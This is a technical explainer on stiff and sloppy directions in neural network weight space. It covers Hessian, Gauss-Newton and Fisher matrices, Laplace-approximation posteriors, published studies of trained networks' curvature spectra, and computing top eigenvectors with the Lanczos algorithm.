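# Stiff and sloppy directions in neural network weight space: low-rank posterior covariances from the top Hessian or Fisher eigenvectors

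## Curvature, Gaussian posteriors, and what stiff and sloppy mean

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small, where the loss measures how badly the outputs match a set of examples. A network with P weights is a point in a P-dimensional weight space, and the loss forms a surface over that space. A short step from the trained point raises the loss steeply in a few directions but hardly changes it in most others. The steep directions are called stiff and the flat ones are called sloppy.

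Bayesian methods can use the difference between stiff and sloppy directions. They replace the trained network with a probability distribution over networks, and the spread of the networks' predictions measures how uncertain those predictions are. The usual choice is a Gaussian, but a Gaussian over P weights has a covariance matrix with P² entries, or 10¹⁴ for ten million weights. A more compact Gaussian has a small variance along k stiff directions and a single, larger variance along all the rest. Storing its covariance takes only k vectors, their k curvatures and the shared variance. Researchers disagree about whether the sloppy directions should have the larger variance, and about how far from the trained weights those directions stay flat.

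### The training loss as a probability

Let the training set hold N examples, each an input x_n with a label y_n, and write f(x; w) for the network's O outputs at weights w. The outputs fix a probability p(y | f(x; w)) for every possible label. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labels that actually occurred:

L(w) = −Σ_n log p(y_n | f(x_n; w))

Squared error is this quantity when the labels are the output plus Gaussian noise. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is this quantity when the outputs define a probability for each class. Most training code minimises the mean over examples rather than the sum, which makes the curvature N times smaller.

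A prior distribution expresses which weights are plausible before seeing any data. The common choice gives every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α, where α is the prior precision. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior to give the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The negative logarithm of the posterior is L(w) + (α/2)‖w‖² plus a constant, and the second term is the weight decay penalty. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) points out that ordinary training with weight decay therefore already finds the peak of a posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. It does not find the width of that peak, which describes which other weights fit the data about as well and are still plausible under the prior.

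A network with two weights can show what the width looks like. Let f(x) = w1·w2·x, with a single data point x = 1, y = 1, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and α = 1. The loss is then 50(w1·w2 − 1)², up to a constant. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits the data exactly, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1). The prior density is higher for smaller weights, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the most probable exact fits.

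### The Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher matrix

The Hessian H is the P×P matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue λ_i is the curvature along its eigenvector. At a minimum of the loss, a step of length t along eigenvector i raises the loss by about ½λ_i t². A stiff direction is an eigenvector with a large λ_i, and a sloppy direction is one with a small λ_i.

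The chain rule splits the Hessian into two sums, a decomposition that Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out in detail:

H = Σ_n J_nᵀ Λ_n J_n + Σ_n Σ_m r_nm ∇²f_m(x_n)

Here J_n is the Jacobian, the O×P matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at example n. Λ_n is the second derivative of the example's loss with respect to the outputs, and r_nm is the first derivative of that loss with respect to output m. For squared error, r_nm is the prediction error divided by the noise variance, and for cross-entropy it is the predicted probability minus the label. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) is the first sum alone. It uses only first derivatives of the network, and for the usual losses it never has a negative eigenvalue. The full Hessian can have negative eigenvalues,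 even at the point where training stops, and these would give the Gaussian negative variances, which is impossible.

Immer (2020) notes in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* that the second sum vanishes when every residual r is zero or when the network is linear in its weights. The GGN is therefore the Hessian of the loss for the network's linear approximation around the current weights. Each example contributes at most O independent directions, so the GGN has rank at most N·O. If P exceeds N·O, at least P − N·O eigenvalues are exactly zero, and their eigenvectors span the null space, the extreme case of sloppiness.

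In the two-weight network at (1, 1), the prediction is exact, so the second sum is zero and the Hessian equals the GGN. The Jacobian is (w2, w1) = (1, 1) and Λ, the inverse of the noise variance, is 100, so all four entries of this 2×2 matrix are 100. The direction (1, 1)/√2 has λ = 200. Moving along it raises both weights and therefore their product. The direction (1, −1)/√2 has λ = 0, because raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount leaves the product unchanged to first order.

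Statisticians derive the same matrix differently, as the Fisher information matrix. For each training input, they draw a label from the network's own predictive distribution instead of from the training set, and compute the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights. The Fisher information matrix is the outer product of this gradient with itself, averaged over labels drawn this way and summed over the inputs. In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), James Martens defines it as the covariance of the log-likelihood gradient over cases sampled from the model.

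This average of squared gradients equals the average curvature of the model's own log-likelihood. For squared error with fixed noise, and for cross-entropy with the usual softmax, Λ_n does not depend on the label, and r averages to zero over labels drawn from the model. Averaging the Hessian over these labels therefore removes its second sum and leaves the first unchanged, so the Fisher matrix equals the GGN. They differ, for example, for a regression network that outputs both a mean and a log-variance.

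A third matrix with a similar name causes a good deal of confusion. The "empirical Fisher" uses the gradients at the actual training labels, and it behaves quite differently. In regression each example's contribution carries the square of its prediction error, so the matrix shrinks to zero as the fit becomes perfect, exactly where the GGN becomes equal to the Hessian. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network the empirical Fisher is the zero matrix, and it shows no stiff direction at all. Kunstner and colleagues conclude that it approaches the true Fisher only if the model is correct and the data are plentiful relative to its capacity. Large networks, which can fit their training data almost perfectly, rarely meet the second condition. Nor is the empirical version cheaper, since one label sampled from the model per input already gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher at the same cost. (Some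 statisticians, to make matters worse, use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine-learning researchers call simply the Fisher.)

In classification, a good fit makes the absolute gap between the Hessian and the GGN small but doesn't guarantee that the GGN dominates. Suppose a two-class network assigns probability 0.99 to the correct label. The GGN weights that example's squared gradient of the output by 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is almost the same as the residual of 0.01 that multiplies the second sum of the Hessian. Both shrink together as that probability approaches 1. The empirical Fisher weights the same squared gradient by 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundred times less than the GGN does.

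### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation turns curvature into a Gaussian posterior. Expand the negative log posterior to second order around the MAP weights w*. The gradient is zero there, which leaves

L(w) + (α/2)‖w‖² ≈ constant + ½(w − w*)ᵀ(H + αI)(w − w*)

The exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian, so the approximate posterior has mean w* and covariance (H + αI)⁻¹. In practice, researchers usually replace H with the GGN, which guarantees a valid covariance. Daxberger and colleagues stress that the method works on a network someone else has trained, since the only extra step is to compute and invert the curvature.

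Adding αI shifts every eigenvalue by α and leaves the eigenvectors alone. The posterior variance along eigenvector i is therefore

1/(λ_i + α)

The posterior variance along a direction is close to 1/λ_i when λ_i is far above α, where the prior hardly matters, and close to the prior variance 1/α when λ_i is far below α. Keeping only k eigenvectors can therefore be enough, because treating every remaining λ_i as zero changes little if those eigenvalues are small compared with α. If they are not, the approximation overestimates the variance in the dropped directions.

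For the two-weight network, the variance is 1/201, or about 0.005, along the stiff direction and 1 along the sloppy one, giving standard deviations of 0.07 and 1. Each weight has a variance of about 0.50, so neither looks well determined on its own, but the two have a correlation of −0.99. A diagonal approximation, which keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, cannot represent this correlation. It gives both weights a precision of 101 and hence a variance of about 0.01 in every direction, which is a hundred times too small along the sloppy one.

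The point (1, 1) is the best fit to the data and very nearly the MAP estimate. The prior moves the true peak slightly inwards, to about (0.995, 0.995), where the prediction is 0.99. The GGN barely changes, with eigenvalues of 198 and 0, but the full Hessian gains a curvature of 1 along the sloppy direction, which halves the variance there from 1 to 0.5. The prediction error is only a tenth of the noise level, but it has this effect because the data provide no other curvature in the sloppy direction. Using the GGN instead of the Hessian therefore doubles the variance in the sloppy direction, while barely changing it in the stiff one.

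### Counting the directions that the data determine

The physicist David MacKay made the comparison between λ_i and α into a count. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, defined the number of "good parameter measurements" as

γ = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + α)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, close to 1 where the data determine a weight combination and close to 0 where the prior does. In the linear models MacKay studied, the MAP estimate along eigenvector i is the value that best fits the data multiplied by this same fraction, λ_i/(λ_i + α). He also used γ to choose the prior, since the most probable α satisfies α‖w*‖² = γ. This amounts to estimating the prior variance of the weights from γ effective samples instead of P.

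Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) call the same sum effective dimensionality in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, and this is now its usual name. They link it to posterior contraction, the total variance of the prior minus the total variance of the posterior. For Bayesian linear regression, the contraction is exactly γ/α. They also prove that a linear model with k more parameters than data points keeps its full prior variance in k directions.

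The two-weight network has an effective dimensionality of 200/201 + 0, or about 0.995. Consistent with the formula, the total variance of its weights falls by 0.995, from 2 under the prior to 1.005 under the posterior. The effective dimensionality depends on α as well as on the data. With α = 200, the stiff direction would contribute only 0.5.

### Two ways to predict

A distribution over weights becomes useful when it yields a distribution over predictions. In sampled prediction, one draws a set of weight vectors from the Gaussian, runs each through the real network and averages the predicted probabilities. In linearised prediction, one replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the trained weights,

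f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

and passes the weights through that. Because the expansion is linear in w, Gaussian weights give Gaussian outputs, with mean f(x; w*) and covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, where Σ is the posterior covariance. Regression then needs no sampling at all.

For the two-weight network at x = 1, the linearised output is w1 + w2 − 1. Its variance is 2 × 1/201, or about 0.01, compared with 2 under the prior. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.1, the same as that of the one noisy measurement. The sloppy direction adds nothing to the output variance, however large its own variance, because w1 + w2 is constant along it. The actual network multiplies its weights, so its output stays nearly constant along that direction only for small steps.

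The choice between the two kinds of prediction is therefore part of the approximation. A covariance built from the GGN strictly belongs to the linearised model, and Immer argues that predictions should come from that model too. Moving along a null-space direction is guaranteed to leave the linearised model's predictions unchanged only on the training inputs. The Jacobian is different at a new input, so the same move may change the output a great deal. This is how a Laplace posterior can become more uncertain away from the data.

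### Where the words come from

The terms stiff and sloppy come from physicists' work on systems biology, where a model of a cell may consist of dozens of differential equations with unknown rate constants. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues reported that the eigenvalues of one such model's sensitivity matrix were spread roughly evenly over many orders of magnitude, and that all sixteen other models they checked from the literature showed the same pattern. The review *Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) cites work from 2006 on the pattern's mathematical origins, with examples from fields outside biology.

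The Michaelis–Menten model of enzyme kinetics closely resembles the two-weight network because, at high substrate concentration, the reaction rate is the product of a rate constant and the amount of enzyme. Monsalve-Bravo, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of sloppiness in model simulations*, fitted the model to five simulated measurements from this regime. A single eigenvalue dominated, and its eigenvector corresponded to the product of the two parameters. The posterior distributions of the individual parameters did not show this.

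Their experiments also show why stiffness should refer to the curvature of the likelihood and not to the narrowness of the posterior. When they gave a third parameter a tight prior, it became the narrowest direction of the posterior, although the measurements carried no information about it. Ranking directions by likelihood curvature gives the same order as ranking them by posterior narrowness when all weights share one α, but the orders can differ when the priors are unequal.

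A sloppy parameter can still be identifiable. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its value, either uniquely or at least within some neighbourhood. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, examined six biochemical models that meet the field's rough criterion for sloppiness, a smallest eigenvalue at least a thousand times smaller than the largest, and found all six at least locally identifiable. For example, suppose a model has two outputs, w1 and w2/100, each measured once with noise of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01, so w2 is very sloppy, but repeating the measurement ten thousand times would raise its eigenvalue to 100. For f(x) = w1·w2·x, however, no number of repetitions can determine w1 and w2 separately, because (2, ½) and (1, 1) give the same function.

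Neural networks also have many tiny eigenvalues, but possibly for a different reason. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) trace the sloppiness to the data. In images, text and sound, the eigenvalues of the correlations between input features span a very large range. Sloppiness is usually explained by a limited range of possible predictions, but they point out that this cannot apply to deep networks, which can fit even random labels. Their mathematics covers linear models and kernel machines, and they extend the explanation to deep networks because these follow similar paths through the space of predictions during training.

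## What the curvature of trained networks looks like

Early studies of curvature used networks small enough that every eigenvalue of the Hessian could be computed. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, did this for a network with two hidden layers and about 5,000 weights. After training, almost all of its eigenvalues lay in a bulk close to zero, with a few much larger outliers. As is usual in this literature, these eigenvalues are for the mean loss, whereas λ_i is defined using the summed loss.

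To see what sets the number of outliers, Sagun and colleagues generated artificial data in 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, one per class, and trained a small classifier on each dataset. The number of eigenvalues above the gap equaled the number of classes. They then trained networks of increasing size on the same 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The extra weights enlarged the bulk but left the large eigenvalues largely unchanged. Some eigenvalues were still negative when training had stopped making progress, though they were far smaller in magnitude than the outliers. In 2018, Vardan Papyan also reported about as many outliers as classes, using methods that work on larger networks.

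### The shape of the bulk

Eigenvalues of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁹ look the same on a linear axis, so describing the bulk as "close to zero" is vague. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) measured the bulk eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. They trained ResNet20, a twenty-layer image classifier with about 270,000 weights, to perfect accuracy on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They then estimated the Fisher matrix from 1,500 images, averaging over all ten possible labels for each, so the estimate can have at most 15,000 non-zero eigenvalues.

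The spectrum had about ten stiff directions, one per class, followed by a tail with no visible end. The density of eigenvalues in the tail was roughly proportional to 1/λ, so there were about as many between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Physicists call this even spread over orders of magnitude sloppy, and here it extended through thousands of dimensions. A shortage of data does not explain the tail, because the bound N·O on the rank of the GGN is 500,000 for this network, which is more than its number of weights, so the bound does not force any eigenvalue to be zero.

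The even spread was absent at the start and emerged during training, as moderate eigenvalues shrank and joined the tail. Growing confidence alone is unlikely to explain this. It would tend to shrink the eigenvalues of any classifier, because Λ_n shrinks as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. But when Bauer and colleagues trained the network on randomly permuted labels, which it also learned perfectly, the number of moderate and large eigenvalues grew and the number of very small ones fell.

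A different curve fits the top of the spectrum. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, estimated the 6,000 largest eigenvalues of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. Apart from about ten outliers, the eigenvalues lay close to a power law,

λ_i = λ_1 · i^(−s)

with s between 1.01 and 1.10. The authors tested the fit on roughly the 1,000 largest eigenvalues, using the greatest distance between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The distance was 0.009 to 0.032 for trained networks, within the critical value of 0.043, and 0.066 to 0.097 for untrained ones. Passing this test makes a power law compatible with the data, but other smooth curves might pass as well. The power law also disappeared in a network with too few weights for its task.

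With s = 1, a power law puts about 10 eigenvalues in the first factor of ten below λ_1, 90 in the next and 900 in the one after, whereas a density of 1/λ would put equal numbers in each. The two studies therefore describe different shapes, though neither found a gap beyond the first few outliers. They also looked at different networks and different parts of the spectrum. A thousand eigenvalues on Xie and colleagues' curve cover only three orders of magnitude, while Bauer and colleagues followed the tail to much smaller eigenvalues.

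*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended the power-law result from convolutional networks to large language models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, report that those models had fewer than a billion weights, and estimate spectral densities for open language models of up to 100 billion weights.

### Why a layer has few stiff directions

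Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, explain the outliers one layer at a time. Let h_n be the vector that enters a layer on example n. Let M_n be the matrix of second derivatives of that example's loss with respect to the layer's outputs, before the nonlinearity. The Hessian of the mean loss for this layer's weights is

H_layer = (1/N) Σ_n M_n ⊗ h_n h_nᵀ

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The formula is exact for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones by zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the outputs of such a network are linear in the weights of any single layer. A layer's Hessian is therefore the same as its block of the GGN.

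Wu and colleagues conjecture that the average of these products is close to the product of the averages:

H_layer ≈ M̄ ⊗ A

Here M̄, the output Hessian, is the average of M_n, and A, the input autocorrelation, is the average of h_n h_nᵀ. This approximation, called the decoupling conjecture, holds when M_n and h_n h_nᵀ vary almost independently from example to example. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of its factors' eigenvalues, so under the conjecture, the eigenvalues of one very large matrix can be approximated from those of two much smaller ones.

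The input autocorrelation matrix usually has one dominant eigenvalue, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so give the next layer's inputs a positive mean. For example, a layer might have 1,000 independent inputs, each a standard Gaussian with its negative values set to zero. Each input then has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Their autocorrelation matrix A has one eigenvalue of about 159.5, in the direction of the mean vector, and 999 eigenvalues of 0.34.

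The output Hessian M̄ has about O − 1 large eigenvalues. Adding the same constant to all O outputs of a softmax classifier leaves its probabilities unchanged, so Λ_n has rank O − 1. Different examples activate different units in the later layers, and averaging over them adds many more eigenvalues to M̄. Wu and colleagues prove that these extra eigenvalues become negligible in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, random weights and random inputs. The added curvature has the same total as the original part but is spread over all the hidden units, so each unit's share is tiny. Multiplying the two factors leaves the layer with O − 1 stiff directions.

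The theorem covers only untrained networks, and Wu and colleagues call its extension to training a major open problem. Their experiments on trained fully connected and convolutional networks support the conjecture reasonably well for the top eigenvectors. Layers whose inputs have zero mean often lack the usual few outliers, as the conjecture predicts, because A is then far from rank one. Batch normalisation, which recentres the values inside a network, can produce such inputs. The gap after O − 1 eigenvalues was also absent when they trained a network on random labels that it had too few weights to fit, which is harder to explain.

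We can conclude less from this argument about the whole Hessian, which also contains blocks that link different layers. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* shows that, for linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation, the Hessian becomes block-diagonal as the number of classes grows. A language model has more than 10,000 classes, one for each token it can predict, so its off-diagonal blocks might also matter little. But when Granziol and Juarev tested block-diagonal approximations on trained language models, the error was about as large as the Hessian itself, and the approximations often pointed in the wrong directions. Explaining the stiff directions of each layer therefore does not yet explain those of a whole language model.

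### Data, labels and depth

A few outliers per layer do not explain the long, even tail of the spectrum, which depends most directly on the inputs. For linear regression with outputs w·x, the GGN is the sum of x_n x_nᵀ divided by the noise variance. Its eigenvalues are those of the input correlation matrix up to a constant factor, so the curvature is exactly as sloppy as the inputs.

Part of this carries over to deep networks. Suppose that no M_n in the formula for H_layer has an eigenvalue above m. The curvature in any direction is then at most that of m·I ⊗ A, where I is the identity matrix. With 100 units in the first layer, the eigenvalues of m·I ⊗ A are m times those of A, each repeated 100 times. So the first layer can have at most 100 eigenvalues above m times the second eigenvalue of A, at most 200 above m times the third, and so on. If the eigenvalues of A shrink rapidly, most of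 the layer's curvature must therefore be small. Mao and colleagues cite a broader result by Yang and colleagues, who found that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix are closely related to those of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix in deep networks.

Mao and colleagues base their own case for the role of the data mostly on networks' predictions. They draw on earlier experiments that compared the predictions of different networks during training on CIFAR-10. The networks had 0.6 to 50 million weights and differed in architecture and training method. Fifty dimensions captured 98% of the structure of the distances between their predictions. Linear classifiers trained on the same images followed similar paths, although they never fitted the data perfectly. The task is the natural explanation, because the networks had little else in common. For linear regression, Mao and colleagues show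 that the paths occupy fewer dimensions when the input eigenvalues decay faster and when the true weights are large compared with the initial ones. More training steps increase the number of dimensions. These results concern the dimension of the predictions, which is a different property from the sloppiness of the Hessian.

The spectrum also depends on how the labels relate to the inputs. When Bauer and colleagues permuted the labels but kept the images and the architecture, the spectrum changed, so the inputs cannot be the whole explanation either. Mao and colleagues point out that eigenvalues can also decay geometrically without sloppy inputs. This can happen when fitting a smooth function of a single number, because the successive terms of its Taylor series, 1, x, x² and so on, have effects that are hard to tell apart on a short interval.

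*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that architecture can split the Hessian spectrum even when the data is balanced. It studies linear networks, which multiply the input by D weight matrices in turn, trained on whitened data, meaning inputs with equal variance in every direction. The map to be learned is equally strong in several directions and zero in the rest. The non-zero eigenvalues of the trained network's Hessian still form two clusters, and those in the upper cluster are D times as large as those in the lower.

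The factor D comes from the number of layers that can make the same change. If the trained network already passes a signal along a certain input direction and produces a certain output direction, any of the D layers can strengthen the link between the two, and their contributions to the curvature add up. If the network uses only one of the two directions, only the first or the last layer can create the link. Simulations for depths from 2 to 7 matched the predicted ratio.

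This proves that uneven data are not necessary for a split, but it explains little of the spread in real networks. Depth would give a twenty-layer network a factor of 20, whereas Bauer and colleagues' tail covers many factors of ten. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, give a more direct reason to doubt that the result carries over to real networks. They also derive the eigenvalues of linear networks with whitened inputs, and predict that the largest eigenvalue rises with the share of examples in the most common class. The prediction held with a standard random initialisation, and roughly held when they added a nonlinearity, but it failed when they used the raw inputs. Whitening makes the mathematics tractable, but it removes one of the main influences on the spectrum.

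Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, offers a more general account that may eventually cover both causes. It treats a trained network as a slightly distorted version of a highly symmetric one. Symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly equal or exactly zero, and breaking it spreads them into clusters and outliers. In the example with 1,000 interchangeable inputs, swapping any two inputs leaves A unchanged, so A can have only two distinct eigenvalues. Real inputs are not interchangeable, so the 999 equal eigenvalues separate. Arjevani analyses three-layer ReLU networks in detail and applies the framework to convolutional networks and transformers, where changing either the data or the architecture can reveal the symmetric network used as the reference.

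For now, the best-supported explanation is that input correlations produce much of the long tail, the classes determine the number of outliers, and depth has a comparatively modest effect.

### Stiff directions across training runs

Two networks with the same architecture and data, but different random starting weights, end up with nearly perpendicular weight vectors. Wu and colleagues found that the stiff subspaces of some of their layers nevertheless overlap strongly. They measured the overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces as

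‖UᵀV‖² / k

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it averages k/P for random ones, with P here counting only the layer's weights. In the first fully connected layer of a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, and in several later layers of deeper networks, the overlap peaked when k equalled the layer's number of outputs.

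The decoupling conjecture explains the peak. If A is close enough to rank one, the stiffest directions in a layer with m outputs change the weights entering each of its m units in proportion to the average input. Such a change shifts a unit by nearly the same amount on every example, much like a change to its bias. Two networks share these directions to the extent that their average inputs are aligned. The average inputs to the first layer are identical, and those to later layers cannot point in opposite directions because their entries are non-negative.

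This makes the shared part rather generic. The few stiffest directions within it depend on the output Hessian, which can differ greatly between networks. Early layers of deeper networks do not meet the condition on A, although some of them overlap for other reasons. A posterior for a newly trained network therefore needs eigenvectors computed from that network. The stiff subspace is more stable within a single training run. Gur-Ari and colleagues reported in 2018 that it changes little after a short initial period.

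### Stiff directions and large weights

Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, compared the k stiffest directions with the subspace that contains only the k largest weights. If the two matched, the stiff directions could be found without computing eigenvectors. The overlap was above chance in all four networks tested, which had from 7,030 to 11.7 million weights, and the excess grew with network size. For ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet dataset, the overlap was more than a thousand times the chance level.

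However, the overlap expected by chance is very low in a network this large. With k = 100 it is 100/11,700,000, or about 0.0009%, so an overlap a thousand times larger is still less than 1%. The paper notes that the overlap may be considered small in absolute terms. Its measurements also ended when ResNet-18 had reached a test accuracy of only 17%, so a fully trained network might behave differently.

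The association between large weights and high curvature is empirical and does not follow from the way weights multiply. In the two-weight network, whose Jacobian is (w2, w1), the stiff direction at (w1, w2) = (2, ½) is proportional to (½, 2), and the smaller weight accounts for 94% of its squared length. Large weights can help indicate where curvature lies in a large network, but they are a poor substitute for the eigenvectors.

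### Choosing k without a gap

Even when the outliers stand clear of the bulk, setting k to the number of classes can leave out directions that matter. The posterior variance depends on where the curvature falls below α, which can be much further down the spectrum than the gap. Published spectra can make the directions in between look flat because they usually show the curvature of the mean loss, whereas λ_i refers to the summed loss. With 50,000 training examples, an eigenvalue of 0.001 in such a spectrum corresponds to λ_i = 50, so if α is 10, the data determine that direction better than the prior does.

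Suppose λ_1 = 10⁵, α = 10 and the spectrum follows a power law with s = 1. About 10,000 eigenvalues are larger than α. Keeping only the top k = 100 treats the 101st, which is about 990, as zero, so the variance along that direction becomes 1/10 instead of 1/1000, a hundred times too large. If the spectrum instead has 500 eigenvalues in every factor of ten, only about 2,000 are larger than α.

The shape also determines how k should grow with the data. If the spectrum of the mean loss stays the same, ten times as many examples multiply every λ_i by about ten. The number of eigenvalues above α then rises from 10,000 to 100,000 under the power law, but only from 2,000 to 2,500 under the even spread. The power law better fits Xie and colleagues' measurements near the top of the spectrum, and the even spread better fits Bauer and colleagues' measurements further down, so it isn't safe to infer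 a suitable k from the first few dozen eigenvalues.

The lack of gaps between eigenvalues also makes it harder to guarantee that the eigenvectors are stable. Xie and colleagues apply a standard theorem that bounds how far a disturbance, such as the noise from using a subset of the data, can rotate an eigenvector. The bound is inversely proportional to the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. For a power law with s = 1, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/i², so the bound is about 10,000 times looser for the 1,000th eigenvector than for the 10th. The actual rotation may be much smaller than this worst-case bound.

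Such a rotation does little harm to the posterior among the retained directions, because neighbours with nearly equal eigenvalues have nearly equal variances. It can matter at the cut between retained and discarded directions. If λ_k is well above α, small disturbances determine which directions receive a variance of about 1/λ_k and which receive the much larger 1/α. If λ_k is well below α, both variances are close to 1/α, so the exact cut hardly matters. A sensible k is therefore large enough that λ_k, on the scale of the summed loss, is well below α, even if the spectrum has no gap there.

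## Computing the stiff eigenvectors

Choosing k this way can require hundreds or thousands of eigenvectors of the GGN, which is far too large to store. With ten million weights, it would fill 400 terabytes in single precision, at four bytes per number. Most algorithms for finding the top eigenvectors need only a function that takes a vector v and returns the matrix times v, so they never form the matrix itself.

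### Products without the matrix

The product of the GGN with v is Σ_n J_nᵀ Λ_n J_n v. Computing it from right to left involves nothing larger than a vector of P numbers. For each example, automatic differentiation computes J_n v, the rate at which the outputs change as the weights move along v, during the forward pass. The next step multiplies the result by Λ_n. For a softmax classifier with predicted probabilities p, Λ_n is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and this multiplication takes only a few operations per output. A backward pass then multiplies by J_nᵀ, as in ordinary backpropagation.

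For v = (1, 0) in the two-weight network at (1, 1), the forward pass gives 1, multiplying by Λ gives 100, and the backward pass gives (100, 100), which is the first column of the GGN. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) checked the procedure on a network with 2,701 weights, small enough that they could form the whole matrix. The procedure's results agreed with those from the whole matrix to within about 10⁻⁸.

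A GGN product takes about twice as much computation as a gradient, according to *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024). Automatic differentiation can also compute exact products with the full Hessian by differentiating the gradient along v. Fernandez and colleagues cite an estimate that these take roughly twice the time and memory of GGN products.

Granziol and Juarev use a simpler approximation for the Hessian. They compute the gradient after shifting the weights by a small step ε along v, and again after shifting them by ε in the opposite direction, then divide the difference by 2ε. This needs two gradients and no special software. The step must be small enough that higher derivatives don't distort the result, but large enough that the difference isn't lost to rounding error, so the best ε depends on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic they recommend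 a step of 10⁻³ to 10⁻², with typical errors around 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the best step is about 0.1 and the errors are around 10⁻².

On the full training set, one GGN product takes about as much computation as two epochs of training. Computing 1,000 products therefore takes about as much as 2,000 epochs, which is more than most image classifiers are trained for. The two ways to reduce this computation are to use fewer products and fewer examples.

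### From power iteration to Lanczos

Power iteration is the simplest algorithm built on these products. It starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication scales the component along eigenvector i by λ_i, so the vector gradually aligns with the stiffest direction. The component along the second eigenvector shrinks by a factor of λ_2/λ_1 per step, relative to the first.

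Orthogonal iteration extends power iteration to k vectors at once and makes them perpendicular after every multiplication. It converges slowly when λ_{k+1}/λ_k is close to 1, as it is in a spectrum without gaps. Under a power law with s = 1, this ratio is 100/101 for k = 100, so each decimal digit of accuracy takes about 230 rounds of 100 matrix-vector products. Fernandez and colleagues rejected the method for this reason.

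Power iteration also wastes information, because it throws away every vector but the latest. The Lanczos algorithm keeps them all and looks for eigenvectors among their combinations:

1. Choose a random unit vector q_1.
2. At step j, compute z = Gq_j, where G is the matrix, and record a_j = q_jᵀz.
3. Subtract from z its components along q_j and q_{j−1}. Record the length b_j of what remains, and divide by it to get q_{j+1}.
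4. After m steps, build the m×m matrix T with the a_j on its diagonal and the b_j on either side of it. Compute its eigenvalues θ and unit eigenvectors u.
5. Return each θ as an approximate eigenvalue of G and each Qu as an approximate eigenvector, where the columns of Q are q_1 to q_m.

The results are called Ritz values and Ritz vectors. Those at the top of the spectrum usually converge first, so m has to exceed k. Edeling and Coveney used m = k + 10, with k no larger than 50. Convergence is easy to check because the error ‖Gy − θy‖ of a Ritz vector y = Qu equals b_m times the absolute value of the last entry of u. Both numbers are already available when the algorithm stops.

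In exact arithmetic, subtracting two components in step 3 is enough, because the symmetry of G already makes z perpendicular to all the other earlier vectors. With rounding, a trace of each converged Ritz vector remains in later vectors, and repeated multiplication by G magnifies it until the algorithm finds the same eigenvector again. Christopher Paige analysed this failure in the 1970s, and the duplicates are called ghost eigenvalues. A ghost takes up a place in the list of eigenvectors and can also make the posterior variance negative, because a formula that reduces the prior variance once for each listed eigenvector would reduce it twice along the duplicated direction.

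The standard fix is reorthogonalisation, which subtracts from z its components along all earlier vectors. The pseudocode in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) does this at every step. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) reports that running m steps requires a total of m products, memory proportional to mP, and further arithmetic proportional to m²P.

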